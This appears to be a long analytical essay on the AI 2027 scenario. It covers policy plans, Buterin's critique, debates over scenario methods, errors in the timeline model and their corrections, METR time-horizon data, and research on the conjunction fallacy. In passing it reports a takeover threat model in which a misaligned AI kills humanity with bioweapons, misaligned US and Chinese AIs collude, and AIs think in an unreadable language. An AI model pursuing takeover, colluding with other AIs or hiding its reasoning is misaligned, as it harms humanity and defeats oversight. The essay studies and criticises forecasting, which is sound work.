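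*AI 2040*, the plan the AI Futures Project recommended in July 2026, has the United States and China agree on a long delay. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander explains that the plan assumes a wise and far-sighted America, while every other country still has to follow its own interests and cheat when that benefits it. The project didn't claim that this was likely. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, report that the project gave the plan, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Even if it does happen, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

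Writing this second scenario exposed another gap. The AI Futures Project wanted both countries to agree to a pause before AI could do the work of the best programmers, but then noticed that neither side could check whether the other was keeping its word, because much of the technology for doing so didn't exist. According to its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the group went back to an earlier point in the story and added a crash programme to develop that technology, which changed what it wants governments to do first.

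They recommend the same exercise for other people's proposals. Many American politicians, for example, want to beat China to AGI. The essayist Gwern, whom the AI Futures Project quotes, asks what America would do with a one-year lead. It might sabotage Chinese laboratories, sell China the technology or just enjoy the economic growth while China caught up, and the slogan doesn't specify which. Another proposal is to make AI companies legally liable for harm. In *AI 2027*, a company with a possibly dangerous system and a rival two months behind would be deciding whether to risk losing control of the future, so the prospect of a lawsuit would hardly matter. The team accepts that liability could still help with smaller dangers, or in a different scenario.

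War games produced ideas that nobody had been looking for. Kokotajlo told Sun about a game in which the players asked their advanced AI to invent a reliable lie detector. Leaders could then submit to daily questioning about whether they were breaking a treaty, so agreements that had seemed impossible became credible. But the fictional president also used the machine to test officials' loyalty, and the game ended in a coup and a counter-coup. Defenders of scenarios can fairly claim that the game gave the team a possibility to investigate, though it didn't show that such a machine is likely.

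### Where Buterin leaves the story

The best example of a scenario revealing a disagreement comes from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he sets aside the two usual disputes, over how soon superhuman AI will arrive and whether it will be dangerous by default. He expects it later than 2027, but he accepts the scenario's world for the sake of argument and examines how everyone in it dies.

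In the race ending, an AI called Consensus-1 releases biological weapons in major cities in mid-2030. They infect almost everyone unnoticed, and the AI then triggers them with a chemical spray. Buterin's central objection is that the AI has become almost godlike by then, while everyone else's defences have hardly improved. The scenario's own graphics show cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, and he argues that people who could cure those could also protect themselves from germs.

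Buterin gives rough figures for technologies that engineers are already developing. Better ventilation, filters and ultraviolet lamps might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of four. Telling infected people at once, so that they stay at home, might cut it by a factor of three, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut the spread by a factor of 18 (4 × 3 × 1.5). A disease that each carrier would otherwise have passed to 15 people would then reach fewer than one person per carrier and die out. Constant genetic monitoring of the air and water would also make it hard for a new germ to spread unnoticed. Buterin thinks a biological attack would still harm people, but that a high chance of even partial failure might deter an AI that already had a comfortable position to lose.

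He then rejects two ways the AI might disable these defences: hacking them and persuading people that they don't need them. An attacker who alone has a superhuman bug-finder would find many weaknesses, but programmers with similar tools can find the bugs before they release the software. He adds that if 100 million superintelligent copies couldn't produce secure code for the systems that keep people alive, superintelligence must be much weaker than *AI 2027* predicts. To counter persuasion, Buterin wants everyone to have their own AI that checks what they are told, and thinks it might be enough for politicians, officials and key programmers to have one.

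Some of the evidence for Buterin's hacking argument is thin, because he illustrates the falling rate of software bugs with a trend from a survey he had an AI compile. His figures for disease describe germs that nobody has designed to defeat the defences. He also expects the second-best AI to install the lamps and filters, but that AI may not be on humanity's side. In the race ending, the Americans and the Chinese each have a misaligned AI, and the two AIs make a deal with each other.

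Lifland and his co-authors care less about the bioweapon than Buterin does. Lifland told AXRP that humans had already lost by the end of 2027 in the story, because misaligned AI was running everything, and that the bioweapon was just one way they had picked for the AI to kill humanity off. He thought a misaligned AI was less than 50% likely to kill everyone. *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* says their forecast doesn't depend on AI being unusually persuasive either. So humanity could still lose control even if Buterin is right about the weapon.

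Buterin and the authors are left with a clear disagreement about whether, when the leading AI becomes dangerous, other people will have nearly as powerful systems that are loyal to them. Buterin thinks that depends on choices people can still make. He agrees with the authors that it would be good to slow down superintelligence, work on alignment and make AI companies more open. But he thinks it is dangerous to restrict publicly available models or to help one well-meaning company win, because either could leave everybody else defenceless. It would have been hard to identify this disagreement by debating only the statement "superintelligence would defeat humanity".

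### One best guess or several contrasting futures

Kokotajlo and his colleagues tell the story they find most plausible and publish odds alongside it. Companies and governments more often follow an older tradition of describing several very different futures without giving odds for any of them. The energy company Shell publishes scenarios of this kind, and climate scientists use a similar set of social and economic pathways.

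The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, has applied the method to AI. Its researchers started with 25 factors that could shape the technology and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold and whether at least 20 countries or regions sign a binding safety agreement. Nine such questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. The centre says the team discarded combinations it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest and revised the results with 20 outside experts, including Kokotajlo and Lifland. *The future of AI* presents the resulting five scenarios, each with two endings. In one scenario, AI progress levels off, and the world gets either cheap, useful tools or a wave of cybercrime. Others describe an arms race and a runaway take-off.

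The researchers decided against giving likelihoods because they wanted policymakers to take each future seriously and think about the decisions that might lead to it. The UK Government Office for Science went further in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which describes five futures ranging from "Slow Burn" to "Take-Off". It argues that calculating probabilities can't remove the uncertainty when even the range of possible outcomes is unknown. It suggests that civil servants test a policy in every scenario to find out where it fails.

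Comparing contrasting scenarios helps to catch plans that work in only one future. A retraining scheme might look sensible if AI helps most workers but hopeless if it replaces them, and an official who has read only one scenario may never make that comparison. Reading several also makes it harder to mistake any one of them for a firm prediction.

Scenarios without odds are hard to use when deciding whether to spend money. Suppose a government can pay £1 billion for defences that would prevent £20 billion of damage if AI takes off and would otherwise be useless. The purchase is worthwhile only if the chance of a take-off is above 5%. If the defences help in one scenario out of five, that doesn't mean a take-off has a 20% chance. The Centre for Future Generations left out futures in which powerful, freely available models cause no large-scale harm, and said this was because they were less useful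 for planning, not because they were unlikely, so counting its scenarios would give a wrong estimate of the danger.

Forecasters who give no odds also find it harder to learn from their mistakes. In the think tank's "Plateau" scenario, AI progress has levelled off by late 2026. That didn't happen, but nobody can say how wrong the researchers were, because they gave the scenario no odds. It is also hard to leave likelihood out altogether. The Government Office for Science says that estimating how likely each scenario is falls outside its scope, yet it states in its key findings that AI systems "will likely" become more autonomous by 2030 and that a few companies are "expected" to keep their dominance. These are forecasts in the kind of language that Kent's colleagues each understood differently.

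Compared with a set of scenarios, a single best guess is easier to prove wrong, and readers can more easily follow causes from one month to the next. But a government that planned only for that story would be badly prepared for most futures. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* recommends using sets of scenarios alongside forecasting, on the grounds that neither AI expertise nor forecasting methods give reliable predictions in this field. The Centre for Future Generations has also called for governments to combine scenario exercises with specific, quantified projections. An official could use contrasting scenarios to find out which plans are fragile, then use explicit odds, even disputed ones, to decide which weaknesses to pay to fix.

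### What the defenders admit

The *AI 2027* team expected some readers to fix on the date, but Lifland told AXRP that more did so than they had anticipated, partly because of the title. Others were annoyed to learn that 2027 wasn't the team's median estimate. He still thought the attention had done good overall, since many readers had come to believe that AI could advance quickly, which was the team's intended message.

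Scenarios have other drawbacks. A narrator has to choose one path, and the AI Futures Project concedes that it would be awkward to write "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI". The story therefore presents firm and weak guesses in the same tone, and readers may spend their time arguing about details that don't matter. The team tried to address this with footnotes and supplements. They also warn that writers can become too sure of a story they have worked out in detail, and may recommend policies that would help only if it came true.

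Kokotajlo also worries that AI companies may show *AI 2027* to investors to raise money, or cite the Chinese rival in it as a reason to cut corners on safety. He told Sun this keeps him up at night a bit, but he thinks the companies would find other excuses if the scenario didn't exist, and that people can't avoid a danger nobody is allowed to mention. His answer about the companies' motives is fair, though he has no more evidence for it than Marcus has for the opposite view.

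The biggest disappointment was how few good scenarios other people wrote in reply. The team had answered the charge of false certainty by saying that *AI 2027* was one of many possible scenarios and that other people would write more, and it offered thousands of dollars in prizes for them. Kokotajlo said about 15 people entered, mostly with very weak scenarios. In one, life went on as normal until a superintelligence suddenly broke out of a data centre and took over. In another, a speech by the Pope led to world government. The team did take seriously a scenario by a writer called Yitzi, in which a market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay the intelligence explosion into the next decade. Lifland still wished that more people had built on the work.

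Without those branches, readers have few equally detailed alternatives to compare with *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo would most like to see one from the optimists at AI companies, explaining step by step how they will make their systems safe and who will control them. He thinks many people at those companies expect something like his scenario but are too busy building the technology to write about it. Keeping quiet is also less risky for them, because nobody can later check a forecast they never wrote down.

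## Whether the AI 2027 timeline model supports its forecast

The plot of *AI 2027* depends on the arrival of the first "superhuman coder", the fictional Agent-3, in March 2027. One of the story's research supplements uses a model to estimate when a real AI system might reach that milestone. In June 2025 the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, went through the method and code and called the model "pretty bad".

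### How METR measures time horizons

The calculation starts from METR's measurements of how long a task an AI system can handle. METR gives AI systems more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled professionals on most of the same tasks. It then estimates how an AI's chance of success falls as the tasks take humans longer. The AI's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. The AI 2027 team used the stricter 80% horizon, which in early 2025 was about a fifth as long.

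The two hours in a "two-hour horizon" refer to how long the tasks take people. AI systems usually finish them several times faster. An AI with this horizon may still fail at other two-hour jobs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are self-contained and have results that a computer can check, and AI systems do worse on messier work. The human times are also closer to those of a new hire than to those of someone who already knows the project.

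Horizons have grown quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee 2026) gives METR's 50% horizons as about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. By March 2025 METR had found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and every three and a half months since the start of 2024, though the second figure came from only a few models. Going from 15 minutes to a working month of 167 hours takes a little over nine doublings, which is five and a half years at the slower rate and less than three at the faster one.

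### The April 2025 model

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) sets a demanding standard for a superhuman coder. With 5% of its computing budget, a company must be able to run 30 copies of the AI for every human research engineer it employs, each working 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The paper uses two methods to estimate when such an AI will arrive.

The first method extends METR's trend. It starts with the 80% horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 15 minutes, and a doubling time of 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's long-run and recent rates. The forecasters then estimated the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic's estimate was a month and a half of human work, and Lifland's was ten years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. They added about four months for making the AI cheap and fast enough, and subtracted about one because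 companies have better models than they release.

Lifland and Jurkovic also had to choose the shape of the curve. Every doubling takes equally long on an exponential curve, while on a "superexponential" one each takes 10% less time than the one before. Lifland gave each of these a 45% chance, and Jurkovic gave the exponential curve 50% and the superexponential one 40%. Both left 10% for a curve that slows down.

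The model also includes a speedup from AI helping with AI research. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that half of AI progress in 2024 came from better algorithms and half from more computing power. AI tools speed up only the algorithmic half. Lifland estimated that they made it about 1.1 times as fast at the start and would make it 8.5 times as fast by the time a superhuman coder arrived, so overall progress would then run at (8.5 + 1) ÷ 2, or 4.75 times the 2024 rate. This speedup applies to all three curves, so even the "exponential" one grows faster than exponentially in calendar time.

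Lifland put more weight on the second method, "benchmarks and gaps". The forecasters first estimated when AI would match the best human score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. They then estimated how many more months AI would need to handle longer projects, larger bodies of code, vague instructions and other features of real work. Lifland's central estimates for these gaps add up to about 42 months at the 2024 pace of progress. The model then shortens that total to account for AI's help with research.

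The computer ran each method thousands of times with values drawn at random from the forecasters' ranges. The first method gave a median of 2027 for both Lifland and Jurkovic. The second gave 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch. The forecasters then allowed for wars, recessions and anything else the models left out, and their final medians were 2030 for Lifland, 2028 for Jurkovic and 2033 for the FutureSearch group. Lifland's 80% range ran from 2026 to beyond 2050. All the model-based forecasts had 2027 among the most likely years.

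### A curve that reaches infinity

The superexponential curve does much of the work in the first method, and a little algebra shows why. Let H₀ be the starting horizon, T₀ the length of the first doubling and α the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the last. The doublings take T₀, then T₀(1 − α), then T₀(1 − α)², and so on. The time needed for n of them is

t = T₀ × [1 − (1 − α)ⁿ] ÷ α

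Solving for n gives the number of doublings by time t, and with it the horizon:

n = ln(1 − αt/T₀) ÷ ln(1 − α)

H(t) = H₀ × 2ⁿ

If the first doubling of the time horizon takes T₀ months and each later doubling takes a fraction α less time than the one before, the first n doublings take T₀(1 − (1 − α)ⁿ)/α months. As n grows, (1 − α)ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so infinitely many doublings fit into T₀/α months. With T₀ at 4.5 months and α at 0.1, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, around the end of 2028.

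| Months from the start | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 9,900 hours |
| 42 | 161 hours | 14 million hours |
| 45 | 256 hours | infinite |

These figures leave out AI's help with research, which would make all the dates earlier. The two curves are nearly the same for the first year, but after three years one reaches a week and a half of human work and the other five years.

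The superexponential curve also makes Lifland and Jurkovic's large disagreement about the threshold almost irrelevant. On the exponential curve, AI reaches Jurkovic's threshold of a month and a half after 45 months and Lifland's threshold of ten years after 73. On the superexponential curve, it reaches them after 29 and 37 months, eight months apart. The value of α matters far more. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the last, the curve reaches infinity after 90 months, and if each takes 15% less, it does so after 30. Yet the April 2025 model fixed α at 10% instead of giving it a range.

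The starting horizon, H₀, doesn't appear in T₀/α. A Reddit user changed it in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation still gave a median arrival year of 2035 for superhuman coders.

### What titotal found

titotal thought the reasons for choosing this curve were very thin. Lifland and Jurkovic had pointed to the faster growth since 2024, but companies had only recently begun training AI systems heavily on long tasks, which could have produced a faster exponential or a one-off jump. They also thought that, for people, moving from one-month to two-month projects is easier than moving from one-day to two-day ones. titotal doubted it, because an amateur can get through a week's programming with tutorials while a year-long project takes real experience, and because AI has much less material to learn from on long projects.

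Their remaining argument, that companies had begun releasing models sooner after training them, implies that progress was slower than release dates suggest. If one model waited seven months for release and the next waited one, they finished training six months further apart than they were released. Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed to drop the argument. METR had also tested a hyperbolic curve, which likewise reaches infinity in a finite time, on models released up to March 2025. An exponential fitted them much better.

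titotal then ran the model backwards to see whether it gave a sensible past. It implied that algorithmic research in 2022 had gone at only about 0.6 times the 2024 rate. Jurkovic's own estimate was that the AI tools of 2022 to 2024 had made such research just 3% to 30% faster than it would have been without them.

For the second method, the team fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores that put human-level performance between early 2026 and early 2027. The simulation instead used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves, and Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031. titotal at first wrote that the team had left these dates out of its write-up and called the omission a falsehood, but then found them in a table, apologised and withdrew the charge. The narrower complaint, that readers would think the fitted curve produced the results, was fair. Lifland and Kokotajlo said the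 curve had informed the chosen dates, and they clarified the text.

titotal also objected that the team had guessed the highest possible RE-Bench score, since a curve fitted without that guess levels off close to the scores AI had already reached. The team had the better of this exchange. Its members knew of solutions that scored about twice as high, so a ceiling near the current scores made no sense.

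A graph on the *AI 2027* website showed a steep curve rising through METR's data, but the curve hadn't come from the model. Alexander called the graph AI 2027's prediction, and Kokotajlo posted it with new results that seemed to fit, though he added that it was far too early to tell. According to the graph's caption, each doubling got 15% easier, while the simulations used 10%. The team later discovered that a bug had distorted the curve further.

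This made the model harder to test. A commenter in tdo's (2025) *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, noted that the graph showed an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, while OpenAI's GPT-5 had managed only 25 minutes in August. The commenter thought this was strong evidence against the superexponential model. But the model's formula, with its central values, gives about 33 minutes for August and just over an hour for December, so GPT-5 was only a little below the model's forecast, though far below the graph.

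To show how little the data settled, titotal drew six curves that somebody could defend with a plausible story about which measurements to trust.

| Assumption about time horizons | Reach Jurkovic's threshold | Reach Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time than the last | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| Superexponential curve with Jurkovic's settings and AI's help | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
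| Exponential growth at the recent, faster rate | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Gentle acceleration, fitted to all the data | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| Exponential growth at METR's long-run rate | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth that soon levels off | never | never |

titotal didn't endorse any of the six or think them equally likely. With only 11 measurements, though, the data couldn't choose between them, and titotal thought it made matters worse to add more parameters, as the team had done.

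### The authors' reply

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 from a bounty they had offered for finding mistakes. They paid the same to Peter Johnson, whose suggestions had already led Lifland to revise the model in May 2025. In a longer reply later that year, they conceded several errors but rejected most of the criticism.

The model implied an implausible past because of a bug in its code. The team had meant to increase the benefit of AI, the part of the multiplier above 1, by a constant percentage at each step, but the code did this to the whole multiplier. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the code gave a multiplier of √(1.1 × 8.5), or about 3.1, when it should have given 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or about 1.9. Fixing the bug made Lifland's median about nine months later. The repaired superexponential curve fitted past horizons quite well, but Lifland and Kokotajlo admitted this was lucky, because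 they hadn't checked the model against the past before publishing it.

These corrections and Johnson's moved Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder in the first method from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability he gave to one arriving by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Lifland and Kokotajlo concluded that 2027 was still a serious possibility, which was the claim they most wanted to defend. In a note added to the original forecast in December 2025, they wrote that it "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

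The AI 2027 forecasters thought they should have given superexponential growth more weight. An AI that is better than people at projects of every length has an infinite horizon by METR's definition. Horizons must eventually grow faster than exponentially to become infinite with a finite amount of computing power and research. The forecasters also argued that very long projects depend mainly on planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes, and that these skills carry over between projects better than specialised knowledge does.

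The argument is sound, but it can't establish when the curve bends. Lifland guessed that the effect becomes substantial at horizons of weeks to months, whereas the model started bending the curve at 15 minutes. When he estimated the difficulty of successive doublings without looking at what his answers implied for the model, his estimates suggested that its curve was too aggressive at short horizons.

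Their answer to the nanosecond test was better. They said that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because how easily the horizon doubles depends on how capable AI already is. Starting at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes adds almost 36 doublings. If each earlier doubling took longer in the same proportion, the first would last about 16 years and the curve would reach infinity after about 163 years. So the formula responds sensibly to its starting point only if the user also changes T₀ by hand.

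Lifland and Kokotajlo called their model the best available and challenged others to do better. titotal declined to offer an alternative and preferred plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Mowshowitz agreed with titotal that the parameters needed wider ranges, but thought titotal was holding the forecast to the standards of physics when people had to make decisions anyway. The economist Tyler Cowen took the episode as proof that warnings about AI need formal peer review. Mowshowitz answered that titotal's critique was the peer review. The critique was thorough, but titotal began it only because the scenario kept spreading, and by then far more people had seen the forecast than would read the corrections.

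Being the best model available is a weak defence, because when the evidence can't show which of six curves is right, even the best of them may still be little help in predicting the date.

### The models that replaced it

The AI Futures Project released its new *AI Futures Model* (2025) at the end of December. It centres on an "Automated Coder", an AI that could replace a company's whole coding staff. The model still extends METR's trend, but it ties the growth of time horizons to computing power and research instead of the calendar. It also estimates how quickly AI would learn to choose good experiments.

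With Lifland's central values, the date for the old milestone, a superhuman coder, moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of the five added years came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that point. The old model's makers had assumed, without noticing, that software improvements never get harder to find. Slower growth in computing power and staff added another year, accounting for the computing power used by experiments added one more, and new estimates for other parameters added the rest. The team said these improvements in method had changed its views more than new evidence had. The April 2025 date had therefore depended heavily on how its authors set up the problem.

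The new model was still very sensitive to the shape of the curve. Kokotajlo's date for an Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034, when he switched from superexponential to exponential growth and changed nothing else. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, found that this one parameter could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

Kwa took up the challenge to do better. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a model with eight parameters instead of 33 and no time horizons. If AI does a fraction f of the research tasks almost instantly and people do the rest, research speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − f), so automating half the tasks doubles the pace. Kwa also left out full automation, and still got a median of 2032 for automating 99% of AI research. This suggests that forecasts for the early 2030s don't depend on the disputed superexponential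 curve. But Kwa based his model on the team's, spent about 15 hours on it and took most of the values from other models and from asking people. He also doubted that anyone could test it against past data, because AI had done so little AI research before 2025.

The dates then moved earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shortened the estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he thought an Automated Coder needed from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone moves the forecast about six months earlier. He may well have been right about Opus 4.6, but he had no measurement to base the new threshold on.

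By August the team preferred to extrapolate "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, rather than time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledged two "huge weaknesses" in using time horizons: nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs, and people disagree strongly about how far growth is superexponential. Kokotajlo put coding uplift at 2, thought the part above 1 was doubling every five months, and expected an Automated Coder to correspond to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, the part above 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

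The starting value is very uncertain. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considered too low because programmers who found AI most useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees put it at 4 in a survey, probably an overestimate. With the other two values unchanged, starting at 1.04 moves the date to spring 2030, and starting at 4 moves it to September 2027. These dates are less than three years apart despite the large difference in starting values, and the forecast never reaches infinity. Uplift is therefore a much steadier basis for a forecast than the old curve, as long as its growth stays exponential.

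Lifland and colleagues also extended the trend in AI companies' revenue, and found to their surprise that forecasts based on horizons, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates. They took this as somewhat encouraging. But the same few people chose the values for all three methods, so the agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasts would be.

Better measurements of uplift are starting to appear. In a pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave people eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster, and randomly assigned them either Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study covered only one task, and because it compared two AI models, it doesn't measure the uplift over working without AI. If METR repeats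 it with each new generation of models, the results could show how fast uplift is growing.

### What time horizons have done since

Measured horizons have kept growing at close to the rate Lifland and Jurkovic assumed, which was a doubling every 4.5 months in their central estimate. On the larger set of tasks that METR (2026) introduced in January 2026, the doubling time since 2023 was about 131 days, or 4.3 months. On METR's older set it was 165 days, or 5.4 months, so the measured rate depends on the choice of tasks.

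Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. If 50% horizons are still five times as long as 80% ones, the April 2025 formula gives about 7 hours for that month on the exponential curve and 8 on the superexponential one, before adding any help from AI. The measured figure is higher than both, but Lee reports that METR's margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours and that David Rein, who works there, called the measurement "extremely noisy". The result supports fast growth but is too imprecise to show whether doubling times are getting shorter.

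METR may not be able to settle this with its present tasks. By March 2027, two years after the starting point, the curves would give 50% horizons of roughly 50 and 190 hours, but METR warned in May 2026, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kokotajlo had feared this problem in December 2025, since testers need ever longer tasks and must pay people to complete them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

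In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from internal data published by OpenAI and Google that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than in METR's tests, because real work is messier. He adds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would suggest.

If real work lagged behind the tests by a constant factor, the forecast would slip by a fixed amount. A factor of 16, for example, is four doublings, or 18 months at the assumed rate. Slower growth would be a bigger problem, because the delay would keep getting longer. Naam's evidence for slower growth covers four months and includes little from Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable figures. It is still a more direct test of whether AI can replace programmers than another point on METR's chart.

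### A correct date and a sound model

Even if 2027 turns out to be the right year, as it still may, that wouldn't vindicate the April 2025 model. Once its makers had corrected their mistakes, the model's median was late 2029, and their next model put the same milestone two years later. The AI Futures Project has since moved its dates earlier, including in November 2026, largely because of evidence that nobody had in April 2025, such as the performance of Opus 4.6 and signs that AI is speeding up work inside AI companies.

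The story's date mostly came from outside the model, so the model's flaws don't show that 2027 was a foolish guess either. The team says it first chose the year based on one member's median, which rested on general arguments about training AI for longer tasks and a crude early version of the second method. The finished model did change some forecasts, though, and was part of the reason Kokotajlo moved his median from 2027 to 2028.

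The model gave some support to the modest claim that a superhuman coder was possible by the end of 2027. In June 2025, before he had fixed the bug in how the model calculated AI's contribution to research, Lifland put the chance at more than 10% even for someone who rejected the superexponential curve. The model gave much less support to 2027 as the most likely year, because that forecast depended on the superexponential curve, which its authors had barely justified, and on code they hadn't tested against past data.

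## What readers take from a dated, detailed story

Most people who came across *AI 2027* read the story, or a headline about it, and never opened the forecasting model behind it. Critics suspect that the story's detail makes events seem more likely to these readers than they are, and that readers take the year in the title as a firm prediction.

### The conjunction rule

An author who adds a detail to a story can lower its probability or leave it unchanged, but can never raise it, because the story now comes true only if that detail does too. For any two events A and B,

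P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

The second factor is at most 1, so the product is never larger than P(A), which is the conjunction rule. Ten independent details that are each 80% likely have about an 11% chance of all being true, just as ten steps did in the multiple-stage problem.

The chance that a whole story comes true depends on how its details are related, and the details of a sensible story are seldom independent. If the first of ten details had an 80% chance and the other nine were certain to follow from it, the chance of all ten would also be 80%. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain automates its coding and then the rest of its research, and the second step is much more likely once the first has happened.

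The rule also applies only to the exact story. Suppose AI could cause a disaster in 200 mutually exclusive ways, each with a 0.1% chance. A prediction of any one of them would almost certainly be wrong, but the chance of disaster would be 20%. Even if *AI 2027* turns out to be wrong about the spies, the committee vote and the bioweapon, that would be little evidence about whether humans will lose control of AI.

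### When more detail seems more likely

People often break the conjunction rule without noticing. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a fictional woman, Linda, who was 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a philosophy student she had cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second answer, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

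Some participants may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who wasn't a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman tested this by changing the first option to a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the feminist movement, and 57% still got it wrong.

Another of their experiments is closer to *AI 2027*, because it involved professional forecasters and a story about the near future. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, they asked 115 participants, mostly professional analysts, about events in the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second event is narrower, but its average estimate was 0.47%, against 0.14% for the first. (These are geometric means, which keep a few very high answers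 from dominating.) The average estimate was also 0.22% for a 30% fall in American oil consumption, but 0.36% for the same fall together with a sharp rise in oil prices.

In both cases the extra event supplied a cause. It is hard to think why two superpowers would break off relations until someone mentions an invasion of Poland. *AI 2027* supplies causes like this throughout. For example, China steals a model, which makes the race closer, so the committee feels it can't risk stopping.

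Even given the experiment's results, it can still be reasonable to change one's mind after reading a scenario. An analyst who had never considered an invasion of Poland had good reason to raise her estimate of a diplomatic break once somebody mentioned the invasion. Her mistake would be to rate the invasion and the break together as more likely than the break alone. Likewise, someone who thinks superhuman AI by 2030 is more likely after reading *AI 2027* may have noticed a possibility they had missed, or may just have been swayed by a good story. They could test themselves by estimating the chances of the broad event and the detailed version side by side. The analysts in Istanbul couldn't do this because each saw only one version.

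The wording of a question also affects people's estimates. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. About 65% gave the second group the higher figure, even though it is part of the first. When Tversky and Kahneman asked instead how many of 100 men belonged to each group, only 25% made that mistake.

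### Imagining the future

Other psychologists have tested whether imagining an event makes it seem more likely. Shortly before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll (1978) asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than did those who imagined a Ford victory. Carroll got a similar result with a college football team's coming season.

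Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter (1982) found that people who imagined being arrested for a crime came to think it was more likely to happen to them. They also tried the method on householders who could soon subscribe to cable television. They told some about its benefits and asked others to imagine enjoying them at home. About 20% of the first group later subscribed, compared with 47% of the second.

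Imagining an event can also make people think it is less likely. Steven Sherman and colleagues (1985) told students about an invented disease that was supposedly spreading on campus, and asked some of them to imagine having it. This made the students think they were more likely to catch the disease when its symptoms were familiar, such as headaches and aching muscles, but less likely when the symptoms were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. A scenario that describes something very strange may therefore make readers more sceptical. The unreliable office assistants in the early part of *AI 2027* are easy to picture, but the later AI systems that think in a language no human can read are much harder to imagine.

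Paul Schoemaker (1993), who studied scenario planning in business, tested how scenarios affect people's confidence in their estimates. He had business students give ranges for uncertain quantities before and after they worked through several scenarios. The ranges generally widened, meaning the students had become less sure, but they could narrow when students found the scenarios too extreme to believe.

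These studies dealt with elections, illnesses and business, so they are only indirect evidence about AI. They suggest that one vivid story tends to raise people's estimates of how likely its events are, while several contrasting stories tend to make people less certain. Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote two endings for *AI 2027*, partly to avoid seeming too confident. But the story splits only in the autumn of 2027, when Agent-4 is already better than any human at AI research, so people who read both endings still see only one date for AI that capable. A researcher could measure the effect directly by giving some people *AI 2027*, others a slower scenario and others both, and asking all of them for their odds before and after reading.

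### Marcus and the thriller

The vivid writing put Gary Marcus off. In *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, he called the scenario a work of fiction made to look like science, like Michael Crichton's thrillers, and suggested that Netflix should option it. He cited the Linda experiment and argued that the scenario persuades readers mostly through storytelling rather than forecasting. The novelist Ewan Morrison helped him identify the storytelling techniques.

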